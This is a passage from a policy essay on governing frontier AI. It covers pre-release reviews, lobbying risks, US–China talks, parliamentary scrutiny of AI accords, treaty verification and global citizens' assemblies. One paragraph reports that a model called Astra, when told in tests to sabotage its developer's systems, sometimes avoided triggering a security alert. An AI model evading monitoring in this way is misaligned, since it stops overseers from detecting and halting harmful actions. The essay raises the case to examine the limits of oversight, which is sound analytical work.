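A fixed deadline also requires spare capacity. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year at random times, and a team of auditors spends 14 days on each. One team would be busy 77% of the time (20 × 14 / 365), which sounds manageable. But models would sometimes arrive close together. Queueing theory gives the average wait before the team could start:

wait = 14 × 0.77 / (2 × (1 − 0.77)) ≈ 23 days

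The average model would therefore miss the deadline. With two teams, the wait falls to about a day. A government that wanted quick reviews would have to pay auditors to be idle more than half the time, or give them other work they could drop for a review.

### Would the delay do more harm than good?

Holding back a model that finds software flaws can leave those flaws open to attackers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, eight weeks after the project launched. If they found flaws at an even rate, a 30-day delay would have left more than 5,000 of these undiscovered on that date.

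However, developers can give defenders access before the public release, while the review is under way, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This works less well for those outside the chosen group, such as a small hospital or an unpaid programmer whose code thousands of companies use. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), but they must know about the programme and qualify. Foreign defenders may have to wait longer. When the government lifted its controls in June, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners. Early access for defenders also doesn't help people who want to use the model for medical research.

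A power to block releases also gives companies a reason to lobby whoever holds it. Amazon invests in Anthropic, sells access to its models and develops competing ones, so its report to the government would have raised questions even if security was its only motive. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* warns that regulatory capture could allow only a few models to be released. The article discloses that Andrew Ng, whose company publishes it, sits on Amazon's board.

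Published thresholds and written reasons should make lobbying harder than it is now. In June, the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers, without a public standard for when such a request is justified. The panel in the illustrative procedure only advises, so a company would gain less by influencing its members. But companies would lobby the officials who set the thresholds, choose the panel and make the final decision. Officials could publish a record of their meetings with companies, although this wouldn't reveal a bias in the thresholds. The procedure would achieve little if the government could bypass it with an export-control order whenever it liked. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

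Another worry is that foreign competitors won't wait. A 30-day review means customers get each model a month late, but the delays don't necessarily add up, because the developer can train its next model while outsiders examine the current one. Governments can also require foreign developers to go through the same review before selling in their markets. OpenAI's decision to delay parts of Astra's development suggests that companies can accept a few weeks' wait when they think the danger justifies it.

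This answer fails if the developer needs the revenue or user data from one model to build the next. Four releases a year could then add up to four months of delay. Separate reviews in Washington, London and Brussels could also take 90 days if run one after another, so the governments would need to share an evidence file and work at the same time. No national review can recall a foreign model whose weights anyone can download. If such a model has the same dangerous ability, holding back the domestic one prevents little harm. Auditors should therefore compare each model with what is already available, as Anthropic did with Kimi K2.7.

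The hardest objection to answer is that a review before release comes too late for dangers that arise inside the company, as the attack on Hugging Face did. The review could start earlier, as soon as a developer can't rule out that a model crosses a threshold. For Astra, that was four weeks before the release.

But a model changes constantly during training, and a 30-day wait for each version would stop most of the work. Outsiders could instead give one-time approval to a set of conditions for internal use, such as isolation from the internet and monitoring that can halt the model. Embedded evaluators could then check that the company follows them. OpenAI already sets some such conditions for itself.

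The effectiveness of approved conditions depends on how well they are monitored. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to sabotage the company's systems, the model sometimes avoided triggering an urgent alert to the security team. The developer would also decide when to report that a model might cross a threshold, unless evaluators had enough access to notice for themselves. If a company used its strongest model only for its own research, a procedure that starts with a planned release would never apply to that model.

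## How could these bodies take part in making and checking an international agreement?

A 30-day review in Washington or London can't stop a company in another country from releasing a model with the same dangerous abilities. Governments could prevent that only by agreement. They have begun several sets of talks on AI, but none has yet produced a binding rule on when a developer may train or release a frontier model.

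### What is under discussion

The most important talks for frontier models are between the United States and China, whose companies build almost all of them. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two governments held a dialogue on AI just before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. At the end of the visit, they announced further talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, in which Washington promised the next exchange "by" November and Beijing promised it "in" November. A Greek report, InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), notes that the White House did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information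 each side would share.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that for the channel to work, both countries would first have to make their big AI companies report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff. The United States has no federal requirement for companies to report these incidents, so the government might not learn of one it should tell China about. California does have a reporting requirement, but state officials said even the attack on Hugging Face fell below its threshold.

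In November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's claim that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation. No written statement from the talks includes that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese state outlet Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said more generally that AI must always remain under human control. Two years earlier, by contrast, the White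 House had published Joe Biden's agreement with Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance includes far more countries but has a weaker mandate. Its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Its mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to discuss cooperation and share good practice. Global Network Initiative's *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas* criticizes "a glaring lack of clarity" about what the Dialogue is for. The second session will be in New York in May 2027, before governments review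 the UN's Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement from 2024. New co-chairs were preparing for it in November, according to Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has come closest to creating binding law. Its Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it on the first day. Parties must make sure that uses of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention takes effect after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members.

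The convention would do little to control frontier models. Under Article 3, a state needn't apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, as long as those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The article also excludes national defence and research on systems that aren't yet in use, except tests that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The NSA's secret tests of models and much of what developers do before a release could therefore fall outside the convention. The United States looks unlikely to ratify it anyway, since Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA reported.

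In Britain, the House of Commons business committee has called for evidence on a global convention in 2027. Anyone can respond to such a call, and diplomats do not yet have a draft to defend.

### Before the talks: who decides what to ask for?

A government makes some of its most important choices before talks begin, when it decides what it wants and what it would give up. In Denmark, ministers must present their position to a parliamentary committee before important EU negotiations, and they can't go ahead with it if a majority is opposed. The committee discusses sensitive positions behind closed doors, so it can set limits without revealing them to the other side.

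The US Congress has used a looser arrangement for trade. A 2015 law set objectives for American negotiators and required the president to give Congress 90 days' notice before starting talks. In return, Congress promised to vote on the finished agreement without amending it. The law expired in 2021, but a similar one for AI could require any agreement to include incident reporting and verification.

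American trade negotiators also consult advisers who have clearance to read draft texts. An expert panel on AI could do the same job and warn diplomats if, for example, a definition left out models that a developer uses only internally. But such a system can favour industry. In 2014, the *Washington Post* found that about 85% of the trade advisers came from companies or trade associations.

A citizens' assembly could advise on what a country should offer. Members might consider whether to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres if China admitted American ones. Security experts would have to explain what the inspectors could learn, but how much secrecy to give up for more safety isn't a purely technical question.

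International consultations already collect opinions on a larger scale. Before the first UN Dialogue, organisations and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Governments were the only group that put building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. This difference is useful to know, but nobody has to act on it. Chagas (2026), in *After Geneva, AI Governance Must Confront the Trust Deficit*, points out that the Dialogue reaches organisations able to take part in multilateral processes. It doesn't naturally reach people such as the *quilombola* communities of Rio de Janeiro, descendants of people who escaped slavery, who associate AI with surveillance.

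### During the talks: observers and reading rooms

In 1979, President Carter signed a treaty with the Soviet Union limiting long-range nuclear weapons, but the Senate never voted on it. When new talks started in Geneva in 1985, leaders of both parties set up the Senate Arms Control Observer Group. Its members travelled to Geneva, heard confidential briefings from the American delegation and met Soviet negotiators informally, but they didn't negotiate. They could tell the delegation which terms the Senate would probably reject while there was still time to change them.

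The Senate approved the resulting treaty on intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to 5 in 1988. President Reagan's popularity with the conservatives most likely to oppose an agreement with Moscow also helped, but the observer group gave senators from both parties several years to understand the subject. A similar group for AI would cost little and wouldn't need a new law. It should include technical staff, since few senators could tell from a briefing whether a verification method would work.

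Legislators who don't attend the talks may still be able to read the drafts. During negotiations on TTIP, an EU–US trade agreement, the governments at first gave only a few members of the European Parliament access to the joint texts. Under pressure, they opened secure reading rooms to all the Parliament's members in December 2015 and to members of the German parliament early in 2016. Readers had to leave their phones outside, could take notes but not copies, and couldn't discuss the details in public.

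A legislator who reads hundreds of pages of legal text without an adviser can easily miss what matters. She also can't explain to voters why a clause worries her. When Greenpeace published 248 pages of the drafts in May 2016, the public could see for the first time how far apart the two sides were on some subjects. A better reading room for an AI agreement would admit cleared advisers and let legislators publicly list the subjects that concern them without quoting the text.

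Campaign groups have had less access to talks on AI. In January 2023, negotiators of the Council of Europe convention moved the drafting into a group open only to states that might join it, reportedly at the request of the United States. Civil society organisations could still comment in the full meetings, but only after the drafting had been done without them. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem at the international AI summits. More such groups can now attend, but they have little influence on the agenda or the outcome. The declaration from the 2026 New Delhi summit, signed by more than 90 countries, has no mechanism for tracking whether they keep their voluntary commitments.

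### When a parliament must approve

A treaty needs 67 votes in the US Senate if every senator attends, so 34 opponents can block it. Presidents have two main ways to make a binding agreement without that vote. They can ask for ordinary majorities in both chambers of Congress, as they usually do for trade deals, or they can rely on powers they already have. Neither option works for every agreement. For example, a president can't use an executive agreement to give a regulator new powers over AI companies unless Congress has passed a law that allows it.

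The British Parliament has less control. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, MPs have 21 sitting days to object to a treaty, but the government decides most of what the House debates and doesn't have to schedule a vote. By 2025, the Commons had never used the Act to block a treaty. The Lords can only require ministers to explain themselves. In January 2024, they voted by 214 to 171 against ratifying a treaty on sending asylum seekers to Rwanda until the government had added more safeguards. The government ratified it three months later.

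The European Parliament must consent to most important EU agreements, and it has shown that it is willing to refuse. In 2007, the EU, the United States, Japan and others announced plans for an Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), which came to cover both fake goods and copyright on the internet. Negotiators kept the drafts secret, so most people learned about them from leaks. In March 2010, the Parliament voted 633 to 13 to demand access. The negotiators published a draft the next month, but they had already been negotiating for nearly two years.

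The EU and 22 of its member states signed the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) in January 2012. Tens of thousands of people protested across Europe in the following weeks, and about 2.8 million signed a petition against it. On 4 July, the European Parliament rejected the agreement by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions, and it never took effect anywhere.

Secrecy contributed to the defeat, but many opponents had also read the final text and thought it threatened free expression. The secrecy had made people suspicious of officials' assurances, and earlier consultation might have warned negotiators to drop the passages on the internet. An AI agreement could face similar opposition if it required monitoring of people who rent computing power and those people first heard about it after the signing.

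### Accords that nobody has to approve

Most of these checks apply only to binding agreements, so they do not cover the dialogue between the United States and China, the New Delhi declaration or the Paris declaration of November 2026. Governments have some good reasons to choose non-binding agreements. They can agree quickly and revise the text as models change, and a modest promise that both presidents keep may be more useful than a treaty that the Senate would reject. But legislators lose their main chance to ask what the promise means.

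Britain's plan for asylum seekers shows that Parliament's chance to examine an agreement can depend on its form. Ministers announced the plan in April 2022 using a non-binding memorandum, so the 21-day rule didn't apply. A House of Lords committee complained that the government had avoided scrutiny of a policy with serious consequences for people's rights. Parliament got its 21 days only after the Supreme Court found the policy unlawful and the government replaced the memorandum with a treaty.

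American law at least requires the government to report some non-binding instruments to Congress. Under the Case-Zablocki Act, as amended in 2022, the State Department must send Congress the texts of new international agreements every month and explain the legal authority for each. The same rule covers a non-binding instrument if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either chamber's foreign affairs committee requests it in writing. The department must publish most of these texts within 120 days, but not classified ones.

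The senior opposition member of a committee could therefore ask for any document that sets out how the incident channel with China works. The presidents' understanding on military AI would be harder to obtain, because there may be no text and the law exempts non-binding instruments that rest on the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. Congress receives the documents only after the government has made its promise, and it doesn't vote on them. A parliament that wanted more oversight could require ministers to publish any significant AI accord before signing it and to answer a committee's questions within a few weeks.

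### How inspectors report without giving away secrets

An agreement to limit frontier models would be hard to verify without seeing trade secrets and information that matters to national security. Inspectors of nuclear and chemical sites have dealt with both kinds of information for decades.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. A state declares its material, and inspectors check the declaration using their own measurements, seals and cameras. The standard agreement requires the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets. Many states have accepted an additional protocol that lets them arrange "managed access" to sensitive sites. This limits what inspectors see but must still let them do their job.

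The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out in detail how this can work. When another state demands an inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also ask inspectors to test samples only for the presence of chemicals relevant to the treaty. The result then shows whether the plant has made a banned substance, but doesn't reveal the recipe for a new medicine. If the host withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance some other way. A separate commission can settle disputes over leaked secrets.

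To check an AI agreement, inspectors might compare a data centre's chips and electricity use with the training runs its owner had declared. They could examine a random sample of the records, and a device could report only whether a run had exceeded the agreed limit. In the 1990s, American, Russian and IAEA specialists worked on similar devices for inspecting nuclear warheads. These would show a green or red light and hide the measurements. Researchers have proposed such methods for AI chips, but no government has yet relied on them under a treaty. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because better training methods can produce a stronger model with the same chips.

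The public learns the conclusions of nuclear inspections but little of the evidence. The IAEA publishes a yearly summary of its findings and sends its detailed reports to member states. Its reports on Iran have often leaked within hours, and the agency's board has published many of them. If the board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it must report this to the UN Security Council. In a report published in 2020, the chemical weapons inspectors blamed the Syrian air force for three chemical attacks.

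Outsiders sometimes find what inspectors have missed. In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building a nuclear plant at Natanz. An AI agreement would therefore benefit from protecting whistleblowers who report a secret training run to its inspectors. California's SB 53 doesn't clearly offer this protection.

Auditors of frontier developers would be obvious candidates to serve as inspectors. An expert panel could advise on the limits and update them as training methods improve. Parliamentary committees with security clearances could read the detailed reports and tell other legislators whether the published summary was fair.

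### Landemore and Tang's global witness

In September 2026, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed that a global citizens' assembly help the US and Chinese governments slow the race to build stronger models. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of developers and governments.

They describe a race among American companies within a larger race between the US and China. The companies and US officials resist binding rules by arguing that China would win if they slowed down. Ending the race between the two countries would remove that excuse.

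Landemore and Tang think such a race is closer to a "stag hunt" than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people think of it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The stag hunt comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which a group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each can catch a hare alone, but a hare is a much smaller meal. Nobody prefers the hare, so a hunter leaves only if he expects somebody else to leave. Landemore and Tang compare the stag to a slowdown long enough to make frontier models safe, and the hare to a temporary lead.

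Invented numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose a government values the four possible outcomes like this:

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We slow down** | 10 | 0 |
| **We race** | 6 | 4 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing down is the better choice when

10*p* > 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be more than one half. Each government needs confidence in the other rather than a world authority to punish it. But if racing ahead of a rival that has slowed down were worth 12 instead of 6, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and no amount of trust would change that.

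Landemore and Tang call for an "assurance mechanism" with two parts. One is verification, which the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could begin to supply. The other is a witness that all parties believe, and the global assembly would fill that role. Evaluators can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government, when the developers engage them and set the thresholds they apply.

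#### Is the race a stag hunt?

The reactions in September cast doubt on the comparison. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for a slower pace, but he thought developers in democracies shouldn't slow down by more than America's lead over China. According to *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), an opinion piece in Eunews from the campaign group Eumans, Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, and China's foreign ministry criticised both fearmongering and "vicious competition". Two months later, Trump called AI "almost completely good", according to VOA.

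A government that doesn't believe in the danger sees little value in a shared slowdown, even if it is assured that its rival will cooperate. But governments may play down the danger in public as a bargaining position, and within two weeks of Amodei's essay both governments agreed to talk about the risks. The two presidents might also value a slowdown more after a serious accident.

#### Could the assembly reassure anyone?

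Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is keeping to a slowdown. In the example above, that is too low for the government to slow down as well. If inspectors would catch half of all violations and never raise a false alarm, a clean report increases the government's estimate to 57% (0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5)), which is high enough. But if the government also thinks the inspectors would hide half of the violations they caught, a clean report increases its estimate to only 47%, which is still too low for it to slow down.

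An assembly without access to the evidence can't improve on the original 40%, because its members would say that all was well whether or not the rival was cheating. They could help only in the gap between 47% and 57%, by giving people reason to believe that the inspectors are honest. To do this, they would have to watch the draw that picked the sites and check that inspectors visited each one. A few members would also need to compare the public summary with the secret report.

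These bodies' lack of enforcement powers matters less. In a stag hunt, where each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does, a credible warning that one side has cheated is enough to make the other resume racing, and that is the penalty for cheating. The IAEA can't punish states either. But the warning has to come before the cheater gains a decisive lead, and a large assembly that meets occasionally would be too slow to give it in time.

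Gaining credibility with both governments would be even harder. If organisers chose 100 members in proportion to population, about 17 would come from China and four from the United States. American politicians would probably object to those numbers, and a Chinese member could take a serious risk by contradicting their government. Beijing, which claims Taiwan as its own territory, might reject the plan simply because of Tang's position.

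Rivals have more often relied on each other's inspectors than on a neutral witness. Under the 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors lived near a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived near a plant in Utah. Argentina and Brazil, which both had secret nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency in 1991 in which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear sites. Inspectors from a rival country have good reason to search thoroughly, so their own government believes them when they find nothing.

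The global assembly seems better suited to helping decide what the inspectors should check, which is close to the task Xiyue would give assemblies of setting limits in advance. If Americans and Chinese in the same assembly agreed that some experiments were too dangerous for either country, politicians in both would find it a little harder to claim that their public wanted a race. This would influence opinion only modestly, and either government could ignore it.

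### Has a global assembly worked before?

In 2021, organisers held a Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis. They picked 100 places by a lottery weighted by population, and local organisations recruited candidates near each one. A second draw chose 100 members who roughly matched the world's population in age, sex, education and views on climate change. The members met online for 68 hours that autumn and winter. Local hosts interpreted for them and helped those without a good internet connection.

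The assembly showed that people with very different lives and levels of education can work on a global problem together. It presented a declaration at the COP26 climate summit in Glasgow, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, praised the project. But the assembly had no formal part in the negotiations, and no delegation had to reply to its proposals. There is little evidence that the proposals changed the summit's outcome. The members discussed published science, which is far easier to share than inspectors' evidence about a rival's AI models.

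Supporters have tried to make such an assembly permanent. Before the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024, Landemore hoped that one would start there and cover AI, but the pact that governments adopted didn't create it. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) bases its case for a global assembly on AI partly on an assembly that was then being set up to focus first on climate.

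The Citizens' Track, a campaign that started in Geneva in July 2026, takes a more gradual approach. Connected by Data (2026) lists the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Iswe Foundation, which promotes citizens' assemblies, among the organisers of the campaign's opening event. The campaign wants communities around the world to hold their own assemblies on AI and feed the results into international meetings. According to Connected by Data's summary of its white paper, the campaign asks officials to create "docking points", places in the official process where they must hear and consider the results. It also asks funders to pay for local assemblies and the organisations that would connect them. In September, the campaign was holding workshops to design a toolkit for the local assemblies.

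Local assemblies can start without a treaty or the consent of the US and Chinese governments, and they could reach some of the people whom the UN consultation missed. But if dozens of groups answered different questions using different materials, their results would be hard to combine, and whoever summarized them would have a lot of influence over the conclusions. The white paper's claim that public participation "cuts through geopolitical and corporate gridlock" is stronger than the 2021 assembly supports.

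The value of a docking point would depend on what officials have to do there. If they only listen, the local assemblies would have about as much influence as the written submissions to the UN. The campaign hopes to connect its work to the UN Dialogue and to the AI summit that Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027, according to Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance*. Before the summit, the Swiss government could announce the question it wants the assemblies to answer and promise to reply publicly to each main proposal before delegates finish their declaration.
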